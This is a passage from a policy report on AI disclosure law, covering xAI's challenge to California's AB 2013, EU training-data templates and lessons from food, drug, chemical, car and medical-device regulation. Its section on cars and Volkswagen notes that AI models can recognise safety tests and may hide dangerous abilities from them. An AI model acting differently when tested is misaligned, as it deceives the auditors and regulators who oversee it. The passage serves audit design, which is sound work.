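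xAI also argued that California was trying to influence the views its models express. It pointed to a passage about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases", but the passage came from a labour federation that supported the bill. Bernal found nothing in the law itself to suggest such an aim.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), which quotes the order at length, shows that he was inclined to see the disclosures as factual and uncontroversial. But he applied intermediate scrutiny rather than *Zauderer*, the other test for commercial speech, because the Supreme Court has made little use of *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising.

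Bernal wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use information about training data. But he thought further evidence might show that general summaries are of limited use or that the law requires more than it needs to. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this claim, but that is not enough for a preliminary injunction.

California's best answer to the trade-secret claim is that a general description is enough. But under intermediate scrutiny, the state must also show that the summary directly helps consumers, which is harder the more general the summary is.

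### Vagueness

Under the Constitution's guarantee of due process, a law must be clear enough for people to know what it requires. xAI complained that AB 2013 never defines "dataset" or "data point", or specifies how general a "high-level summary" can be. The act's list of topics is also open-ended, so a developer could cover all twelve listed topics and still not be sure it had done enough.

Bernal thought the list made the phrase "high-level summary" clear enough. He noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without apparent difficulty, and that under Ninth Circuit precedent even a law with no list of factors can be clear enough. He left some questions open, including whether a developer must describe the data behind a system it has licensed from someone else, though xAI hadn't said it had any such systems.

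A law can be clear enough to be constitutional and still be hard to enforce. This one doesn't define "data point", so two developers with the same data could report very different totals without either being clearly wrong. California could solve much of this problem by publishing definitions and a sample summary, but Sokhansanj noted in January that the attorney general had issued no guidance. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the state's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor and enforce the law. Enforcement would probably be through California's Unfair Competition Law.

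### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In its opening brief in May, it argued that Bernal had accepted that "consumer curiosity" can't justify compelled speech, and had then refused the injunction because California might later prove some better reason, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). California replied in July that facts which help people choose between AI models are "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reported.

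Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a non-profit known as LASST, filed a friend-of-the-court brief supporting California with 28 scholars and civil society groups. The brief compares the summaries to ingredient labels and points out that xAI's lawyers compared training data to ingredients when they argued about trade secrets. LASST has good support for asking the court to apply *Zauderer*, because the Ninth Circuit held in 2019 that it can apply even when a disclosure isn't meant to prevent deception. The Knight First Amendment Institute also filed a brief for the state. Its announcement, *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, argues that governments need substantial leeway to require accurate information about products.

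xAI relies on *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a 2024 decision in which the Ninth Circuit rejected a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated certain kinds of controversial content. LASST replies that those reports would have revealed the companies' opinions, while a data summary only states facts. This is convincing for most of the twelve topics, such as when a developer collected its data. It is less convincing for the topic that covers the purpose of any data cleaning. A developer that had removed posts it considered hateful would have to say something close to a moderation policy.

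The judges heard oral argument on 18 November 2026. Citing Reuters, Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The question is natural because the act's list is open-ended. One possible limit is that the state can demand only facts about a particular product that could reasonably affect a customer's choice. Under that limit, the state could require a developer to disclose the types of data in a model, but probably not the developer's views on copyright law.

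The court had not published a decision by 28 November. The appeal concerns only the injunction, and Bernal has paused the rest of the case until the appeal ends. Developers still have to publish their summaries.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad First Amendment ruling for xAI could reach far beyond training data and threaten California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, while a ruling based on trade secrets or vagueness would probably damage them less. The Ninth Circuit's decisions don't bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, but companies there would certainly cite a favourable one. Even if California wins under intermediate scrutiny, companies will find it easier to challenge disclosure laws than they would under *Zauderer*.

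### The climate ruling

Nine days before the xAI argument, the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California climate laws that business groups had challenged as compelled speech. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) sets out the result:

| Required disclosure | Companies covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from sources the company owns or controls (Scope 1) | Revenue above $1 billion | May proceed |
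| Emissions from the energy it buys (Scope 2) | Revenue above $1 billion | May proceed |
| Other indirect emissions, such as those of suppliers and customers (Scope 3) | Revenue above $1 billion | Paused, probably unconstitutional |
| Climate-related financial risks, every two years | Revenue above $500 million | Paused, probably unconstitutional |

A plausible explanation for the split is what a company has to do to comply. It can measure its own fuel use and read its electricity bills. But reporting on suppliers and customers relies on estimates of what other people do, and reporting on climate risk requires predictions and judgements about a politically contested subject.

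If courts apply the same distinction to AI, most of a training-data summary should be on the safer side, because a developer knows what data it collected or bought, and when. Some entries are harder, such as whether a dataset bought from a broker contains personal information, since someone else gathered the data. For these, the developer could state what the seller told it and what it checked.

Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments under SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois look more vulnerable. Like the climate-risk reports, they require a company to judge how likely a future harm is. But they might survive because they concern a particular model that people can use, and because a developer mainly has to summarise assessments made under its own safety framework. A legislature could reduce the legal risk by focusing on test results and the conditions of each test, which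 are facts, and relying less on the developer's opinion of whether the danger is acceptable.

### How the EU sets the limit

The European Commission decided most of these questions in advance. Its Template lets providers leave out licensors' names and exact dataset sizes. More sensitive information goes to the AI Office, whose officials must by law keep it confidential. Providers therefore know before they start writing roughly what they can keep from the public.

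The Template also makes some failures easier to identify, such as the missing domain names in OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's general descriptions of websites might still satisfy AB 2013, which requires only a high-level summary with the "sources or owners" of datasets. But even a detailed form can be ambiguous, as the dispute over the "top 10%" of domains shows.

### What rivals could learn

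The more specific a source list is, the more useful it is to a rival. A competitor learns nothing from "public internet data", because every large developer uses it. The name of a small archive with unusually good engineering manuals could be valuable, since a rival could immediately approach the owner. The exact settings of a developer's quality filter might also save a competitor months of experiments, whereas a statement that the developer removed duplicates is of little use. Dataset size matters less, especially as AB 2013 allows developers to report it in general ranges.

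AB 2013 doesn't clearly require any of the more valuable details. OpenAI and Anthropic have published summaries under the law without suing. OpenAI's summary groups its data into broad sources, such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data, and xAI's disclosure is similarly general. Sokhansanj argues that if the attorney general accepts such summaries, xAI will have to show why complying would burden it more than it burdens its competitors. xAI has also published an EU summary for Grok, so nothing in that document can still be secret.

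These examples show only that general disclosures do little harm. California hasn't said they are sufficient, and xAI fears the state will demand more. According to Popular AI, the company argued in its reply brief that even a partial account of its sources could reveal to rivals what data to collect. That is plausible if the account names an unusual source, but it isn't a good reason to withhold the other sources.

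xAI's motion also claims that competitors are the only people likely to benefit. Rightsholders would disagree. Two publishers and a group of authors have filed three lawsuits alleging that the companies behind Grok trained it on pirated books, as Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books* reports. A list of sources could help them or clear the companies. A developer may have good reason to fear such lawsuits, but that is different from losing a competitive advantage, which is the harm xAI relies on in its trade-secret claim.

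### Different details for different readers

A law can protect real secrets by giving different readers different amounts of detail. SB 53 already does this to some extent. Sokhansanj notes that it lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish and keeps such secrets out of the government's own public reports. He calls these provisions a "safety valve". AB 2013 has nothing like them. A revised version might divide the information as follows:

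| Reader | What the developer would provide | How the law would protect secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Types of source, large public datasets, main crawled domains and size ranges | Leaves out unusual private sources |
| Rightsholders | Whether it used a particular work or website | Answers only about their own material |
| Vetted researchers | A searchable copy of the data and the filter rules | Supervised access and a confidentiality agreement |
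| Regulator | Every source and licensor, exact sizes and cleaning records | A legal duty of confidentiality |

This would weaken the trade-secret claim, because rivals would never see the most valuable details. It should also weaken the speech claim. On appeal, xAI has argued that AB 2013 differs from the drug-reporting law in *Stolfi* because drug manufacturers reported to a state agency, which then published whatever wasn't a trade secret. If that difference matters, a law that requires developers to send sensitive details to an agency should be easier to defend than one that makes them publish those details.

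The main danger is that developers will label too much as secret. A law could require them to justify each omission to the regulator and let the regulator publish anything that doesn't qualify as a trade secret, after giving the developer time to appeal. It could also limit how long some information stays protected. The name of an archive might be worth protecting for two years, but by then the developer's rivals will probably have found it or trained on something better.

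Consumers would see only the public part, so a confidential list wouldn't by itself serve the purpose California gives for AB 2013. The list also wouldn't help anyone if the regulator lacked the staff to read it. Vetted researchers could do some of the checking, provided they were free to publish their conclusions without naming the protected sources. For example, they could report that a developer's public summary had left out a whole category of data.

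## How food, drug, chemical, car and medical-device rules handle disclosure

American food companies must print how much fat a serving contains, but they can keep their recipes secret. They list ingredients in order of weight without quantities, and can group many flavourings as "natural flavor". This mostly avoids the conflict between useful detail and trade secrets that California faces over AB 2013. Long-established rules also require drug, chemical, car and medical-device makers to disclose information, and several of those rules have failed in ways that the laws on foundation models could repeat.

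### Food labels

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets companies decide how to work out the figures on a nutrition label, but it sets out in advance how it will check them. FDA's *Guide for Developing and Using Data Bases for Nutrition Labeling* (1998) describes the method:

1. FDA takes one package from each of 12 randomly chosen shipping cases in a lot, such as a day's production.
2. A laboratory combines the 12 into one sample and measures the nutrients, generally by published standard methods.
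3. FDA compares the result with the label.

ratio = (laboratory value ÷ label value) × 100%

| Nutrient | Ratio needed to pass |
|---|---|
| Vitamins, minerals, protein or fibre that the company added | At least 100% |
| The same nutrients occurring naturally, and most carbohydrates | At least 80% |
| Calories, sugars, fat, saturated fat, cholesterol and sodium | No more than 120% |

Suppose a drink's label lists 6 mg of vitamin C and the laboratory finds 4.8 mg, 80% of the listed amount. The label passes if the vitamin comes from the fruit but fails if the company added it, presumably because a company can control what it adds. A food labelled as having 6 g of fat fails if the laboratory finds 8 g, 133% of the listed amount.

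A food that misses the 80% limit is "misbranded", according to the regulation quoted in OFW Law's *Declaring Small Amounts of Nutrients and Dietary Ingredients on Nutrition Labels*. FDA allows for the normal variability of the laboratory method.

The tolerances depend on the direction of the error. A company can put somewhat more vitamin C or less fat in its food than the label states, because those errors don't make the food look healthier than it is. A rule for foundation models could work the same way. If a provider stated that its model misreads 5% of prescriptions, a limit of 120% of the stated figure would allow a measured error rate of up to 6%.

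The test would have to be fairly large. In a test of 1,000 prescriptions, a model with a true error rate of 5% would show an error rate above 6% by chance about one time in 15. The provider and the regulator would also have to agree on which prescriptions to use, since handwriting, language and image quality all affect the result. Food chemists don't have this problem, because a gram of fat is the same in any food.

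### Drugs

A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until it has convinced the FDA that the drug is safe and effective for a particular use. The main evidence comes from clinical trials, in which researchers choose a primary outcome in advance, such as the share of patients alive after a year. FDA reviewers can examine the underlying patient data. A company that withholds important evidence risks losing the approval and all the sales that depend on it.

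Sponsors have a separate duty to publish trial results, and their record on it is much worse. A 2007 law requires the sponsors of many trials to post results on the public register ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of collecting the last data on the primary outcome. People disagreed about which trials the law covered until a detailed rule settled most of the question in 2017. FDA could fine sponsors who didn't comply more than $10,000 a day.

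DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked every trial they could identify as due under the new rule by September 2019. Of 4,209 trials, 40.9% had reported results on time and 63.8% had reported them at all. The on-time share had not improved since July 2018.

After adjusting for differences between trials, DeVito and colleagues found that companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and other non-industry sponsors. The US government's own trials had the lowest on-time rate, at 31.4%. The researchers estimated that FDA could have collected over $4 billion in fines, but they found no record of any being imposed.

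More recent figures suggest some improvement. In April 2026, FDA said 29.6% of trials very likely to fall under the duty had no results on the register, compared with 36.2% in the 2019 study. The two figures come from different methods, and FDA didn't state which years its analysis covered, so the difference isn't a reliable measure of progress. In *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*, Tidmarsh cites research he co-authored, which found that reporting had improved after 2017, though many trials still broke the rules.

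FDA has mostly relied on reminders. On 30 March 2026 it wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials. McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* counts 232 preliminary warnings since 2013, but only eight formal notices and no fines. FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement list likewise had eight entries and no penalties in July. Russo's (2026) *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* reports that FDA sent the letters to Duchesnay and Addex in October.

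The register at least made the failure measurable. Each trial has an entry with a completion date, and its sponsor is legally responsible for keeping the entry accurate, so DeVito and colleagues could build a website that names every overdue trial. Earlier researchers had reported much lower rates, but they had unavoidably counted trials that the law didn't cover. AIAL has no such register to use when it lists missing training-data summaries. A public register of models and their release dates would make this much easier.

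### Chemicals

The EU's chemicals law, REACH, requires companies to register safety data with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) before they make or import a tonne or more of a substance a year, with some exemptions. This rule is commonly known as "no data, no market". Larger tonnages require more data. The data cover "endpoints", such as whether the substance causes mutations or builds up in fish, and most endpoints have a standard laboratory test.

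Before ECHA registers a substance, it checks that the file is complete. That check doesn't cover the quality of the data, so a company can start selling with a poor file and may not hear from ECHA for years.

In *REACH Compliance* (2020), Oertel, Menz and colleagues examined files on substances produced or imported at 100 to 1,000 tonnes a year. They screened 2,053 files and studied 500 in more detail. Averaged over the endpoints, 45% of the entries complied, 24% did not, and the researchers couldn't settle the other 31% within the project. The failure rate by their criteria was therefore between 24% and 55%.

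Substances above 1,000 tonnes seemed to do worse, possibly in part because they need the most data. In interim results from the German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), their average compliance was 31%, with 32% non-compliant.

Chemical companies can legally skip the standard tests if they give a justification, and they often do. One common method is read-across, which uses results from a similar substance. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) found that companies departed from the standard tests for about 70% of the endpoints assessed, and that their justifications were often insufficient. The EU's Code of Practice for foundation models similarly lets a provider skip outside testing if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The record in chemicals gives the AI Office reason to check whether such arguments hold up, rather than just note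 that the provider has made one.

Most companies improved their data once ECHA demanded it. ECHA slides covering 2008 to 2017 show that 1,235 of 1,442 completed evaluations, or 86%, ended with compliant information. In 2025, ECHA handled 241 replies and judged 70% of them sufficient, according to Product Safety Letter's *ECHA Faulted 208 for REACH Data in 2025* (2026). The EU decided in 2020 to raise the minimum share of files that ECHA must check from 5% to 20%. But ECHA's latest report on the law still lists data quality and late updates among the problems, according to SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026).

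Companies can also overlook their duties when one product is part of another. The trade site Chemycal reports that inspectors checking imports found 7% of substances non-compliant when imported on their own, but 32% when imported in a mixture. The checks targeted suspicious goods, so neither figure is an overall rate. An importer of paint, for example, may not realise that it has duties for a chemical in the paint. A European firm selling software that contains a foreign foundation model could make the same mistake, because the firm can become the model's legal provider if the developer has ruled out use in the EU.

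### Cars and the Volkswagen case

Carmakers have to show that a new model's exhaust stays within legal limits, which the EU sets in milligrams per kilometre. For decades the official test took place in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers through a fixed series of speeds. This made results comparable but also made the test easy for software to recognise.

Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as speed, air pressure, how long the engine had been running and whether anyone was turning the steering wheel. The software ran the emission controls fully during tests and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

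The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned the tests that exposed the difference between road and laboratory emissions. In 2013, engineers from West Virginia University fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on American roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens then passed the standard test in a California government laboratory.

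These measurements showed that something was wrong but not why. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year and carried out a recall that barely helped. It admitted installing the software in September 2015, after regulators made clear they wouldn't approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The road tests led to the admission only because regulators followed them up and could keep new cars off the market.

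Regulators then made the tests less predictable. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced that it would add driving conditions that carmakers couldn't anticipate. In September 2017 the EU began to require road tests for new types of car, a change it had been preparing before the scandal. At first it allowed nitrogen oxide emissions on the road to reach 2.1 times the laboratory limit, or 168 milligrams per kilometre for a diesel car instead of 80, but it later reduced the allowance. Since September 2020 the European Commission has been able to test cars already on sale and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car.

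*Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026) uses the term "the Volkswagen problem" for the challenge of making AI safety tests resistant to deception. Models can recognise tests even when nobody has programmed them to, so an honest provider may have the problem too. The nearest equivalent to a road test would be for an auditor to buy ordinary accounts under other names and compare the answers with those from the official test. The auditor could also study a sample of real conversations, with personal details removed.

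Both methods would work well for common faults, such as wrong medical advice, but would be much weaker for rare dangers. A car emits fumes whoever is driving, but a model's ability to help make a weapon may not appear in millions of ordinary conversations. Auditors would still need to test for that ability deliberately, and a model is most likely to detect tests of that kind.

### Medical devices and the PIP case

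In the EU, private companies called notified bodies certify most higher-risk medical devices. The manufacturer chooses and pays its notified body, much as a large developer in Illinois will choose and pay its auditor.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had approval to make breast implants with medical-grade silicone but filled many of them with a cheaper industrial gel. Its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. Jean-Claude Mas, PIP's founder, told police he had ordered staff to hide the evidence from the certifier. French government inspectors discovered the gel in March 2010, after surgeons had reported unusually frequent ruptures. By then, at least around 300,000 women had PIP implants. A French court convicted Mas of fraud in 2013.

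A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland, arguing that it would have found the fraud if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to investigate only when they had evidence of a possible problem. PIP's paperwork described an acceptable implant, so a certifier that relied on it had little reason to look further.

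Schmitt's argument about invoices applies well to AI. If a provider's data-centre records show twice as much training compute as the model's declared size and token count imply, the auditor should ask what the extra compute was for. The explanation may be innocent, such as repeated passes over the data or failed runs, but the auditor has evidence from records that the provider didn't write for the audit.

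The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires certifiers to make a surprise visit to each manufacturer at least once every five years and to test samples of the product. National and Commission experts jointly assess the certifiers. A panel of independent specialists reviews the clinical evidence for some of the riskiest devices. For implants and other devices in the highest risk class, the manufacturer must generally publish a summary of safety and performance.

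Under the EU's medical-device reform, manufacturers still choose and pay their certifiers. Pollution audits in Gujarat showed that this arrangement can corrupt results. There were also too few approved certifiers. In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, partly because it feared that hospitals would run out of products they needed. A strict audit law for foundation models could face a similar shortage of auditors.

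### The case for an FDA for AI

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) draws on interviews with 20 experts to argue that governments should oversee foundation models somewhat as the FDA oversees the riskiest medical devices. According to the paper, the models are more novel than those devices and at least as complex, and their risks could be just as severe. A fault in one model can also spread to thousands of products built on it.

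The central proposal is an approval gate that would require a developer to show that its model is safe enough before selling it. Third-party audits would supply part of the evidence. Regulators would learn about large training runs in advance and could demand further evidence after release. Developers would also report incidents and near misses. A second gate would cover risky uses, with existing agencies judging the uses they understand.

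Shifting the burden of proof to providers would give them a stronger reason to disclose information. Under most current AI laws, a provider that publishes a vague document can keep selling while an official decides whether it has broken the law. If approval were required first, the provider couldn't sell until it had supplied the missing information. Experience with drug regulation supports the proposal, because companies give FDA the data it needs for an approval but have often ignored the duty to post results.

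Approval also needs a regulator with enough staff. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that Britain's nuclear regulator has around 700 staff and a budget of about £90 million, and argues that an EU AI agency should have far more funding. The AI Office's safety team is much smaller than the nuclear regulator.

The institute acknowledges several limits. High compliance costs could protect large companies from smaller competitors, so the institute suggests lighter rules for small firms with few users. Regulators would depend on the industry for expertise, which could make them too sympathetic to it. The FDA mostly judges a device in a narrow medical setting, whereas a foundation model may have unexpected abilities.

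AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation* finds that the FDA's approach translates best to finished applications, where a regulator can check whether a product is safe and works as intended. For the underlying model, it may be impossible to list all the possible harms in advance. The institute suggests looking to financial regulation, which has had to deal with risks that spread through a whole system.

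### Where the comparison breaks down

AI Now's objection is strongest against a general finding that a model is "safe". A drug has an approved use, so a trial can compare its benefits and side effects in the patients who would take it. A general-purpose model may translate contracts in one office and answer questions about chest pain in another, and no single trial could cover both. Doctors do prescribe drugs for unapproved uses, but a drug has far fewer possible uses than such a model.

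A narrower check before release could avoid much of the difficulty. The regulator would test the model itself only for a short list of severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and leave ordinary uses to the agencies that oversee medicine, finance or transport. These tests would miss dangers nobody had thought of, so the regulator would also need incident reports and the power to restrict a model after release.

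Models also change after release more easily than most regulated products, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. Medical-device law offers a partial solution. FDA lets makers of some devices, including ones that use AI, submit a plan that specifies what may change later and how the company will test it, and FDA doesn't need to approve each change that follows the plan. Foundation model providers could do the same for routine updates, but they would still need a new review for changes outside the plan, such as giving a model the ability to run code unsupervised.

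The lack of an agreed measure of harm is a harder problem. Milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre is an imperfect measure, but everyone can measure it and a higher figure is worse. A score of 70% on a hacking benchmark doesn't convert into a number of successful attacks, which also depends on who has access to the model and how well companies defend themselves. Regulators could set rules for single, well-defined measurements, such as the error rate on a particular set of prescriptions, long before anyone agrees on an overall measure of danger.

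This gap affects the three duties unequally. Training data already has usable units, such as tokens, hours of video and domain names, so a rule for training-data summaries could resemble food-labelling rules fairly closely. An audit of whether a company followed its written procedures doesn't need a measure of harm either. The older industries' rules are least directly useful for capability documentation.

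### When disclosure changes behaviour

Even accurate disclosure may have no effect. In *The Effectiveness of Regulatory Disclosure Policies* (2006), David Weil, Archon Fung, Mary Graham and Elena Fagotto compared eight American disclosure systems, including nutrition labels and company accounts. They concluded that disclosure works when it becomes "embedded" in the routines of both the people who use it and the companies that provide it. Fung, Graham and Weil developed the idea in their book *Full Disclosure* (2007). People have to find the information when they make a decision, understand it and act on it. The company then has to notice their response and have a reason to improve.

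Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles became a favourite example of disclosure because diners see a large letter in the window when they choose where to eat. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose after the county introduced the grades and that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell. But when Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) reexamined the health data, they traced the apparent fall to an earlier salmonella outbreak and found no evidence that the grades had reduced illness. Scores may have risen partly because inspectors became more generous.

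The evidence on food labels is better, especially for their effect on manufacturers. Siyi Shangguan and colleagues (2019) combined 60 studies of food labelling and found that labels reduced people's calorie intake by about 7%, while manufacturers cut the artificial trans fat in their products by about 64%. A company may change its recipe to avoid printing a bad number, even if few shoppers would have read it. Providers might likewise drop a pirated source, but only if the form would otherwise require them to name it.

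In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider doubt that mandated disclosure usually works, because it depends on a long chain of unlikely events. Lawmakers have to choose the right information, companies have to present it well, and ordinary people have to read it, understand it and use it in an unfamiliar decision. Most people don't want to do this and would prefer simple advice. Disclosures also compete with one another for attention, so adding more makes the problem worse. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think disclosure remains popular because it costs governments little and lets lawmakers appear to have acted.

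Their criticism is convincing when applied to California's stated purpose for AB 2013, which is to help consumers decide whether to trust an AI system. Someone who wants help with a letter is unlikely to look up the developer's twelve-topic summary first, and if they did, it is hard to say what they should do differently after reading that the data included "publicly available" text.

It applies much less to readers with a specific question and a reason to look for the answer. A newspaper publisher that finds its domain in a training-data summary can ask for a licence. A hospital choosing between two models can compare their error rates, if it gets them, and use them in its contract. Regulators and auditors read documents as part of their job. Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that experts will reliably read disclosures for consumers, but these readers are acting for themselves or doing their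 jobs.

A legislature could identify what each reader has to decide, then choose disclosure fields that inform that decision. A publisher would need the domain names of training-data sources, a hospital would need error rates on relevant tasks, and a consumer might need only a short warning or a grade from an independent body. Long narrative answers would be hard to justify for any of them.

### The six systems compared

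The table compares American rules for food and drugs, and European rules for chemicals, cars and higher-risk medical devices, with the current rules for foundation models.

| | What companies disclose | Unit | Test | To whom | Who checks | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food labels | Nutrients and ingredients | Grams, milligrams or calories per serving | Laboratory analysis of 12 packages combined | Shoppers | FDA, by sampling | The food is misbranded, and FDA can seek its seizure |
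| Drugs | Trial data for approval; summary results for the register | The outcome chosen before each trial | Clinical trials | FDA and, for results, the public | FDA | No approval means no sale; late results can bring daily fines, but none by July 2026 |
| Chemicals | Hazards and exposure | Set for each endpoint | Standard laboratory tests or a justified alternative | ECHA, with much of the data public | ECHA for a share of files; national inspectors | No registration means no sale; poor data lead to a demand for more |
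| Cars | Pollution and fuel use | Milligrams of pollutant or litres of fuel over a set distance | Laboratory and road tests | Approval authorities; buyers for fuel use | Approval authorities and the Commission | Recall, loss of approval or a fine per car |
| Medical devices | Technical file; public summary for the riskiest | Depends on the device | Device standards and clinical evidence | The certifier, authorities and partly the public | A private certifier that the manufacturer pays | Loss of certificate or recall |
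| Foundation models | Data sources, test results and risk summaries | Size bands and domain names for data; none agreed for capabilities | Mostly the provider's choice | The public, regulators and downstream developers | The AI Office and state officials; paid auditors in Illinois from 2028 | Fines; in the EU also restriction or withdrawal |
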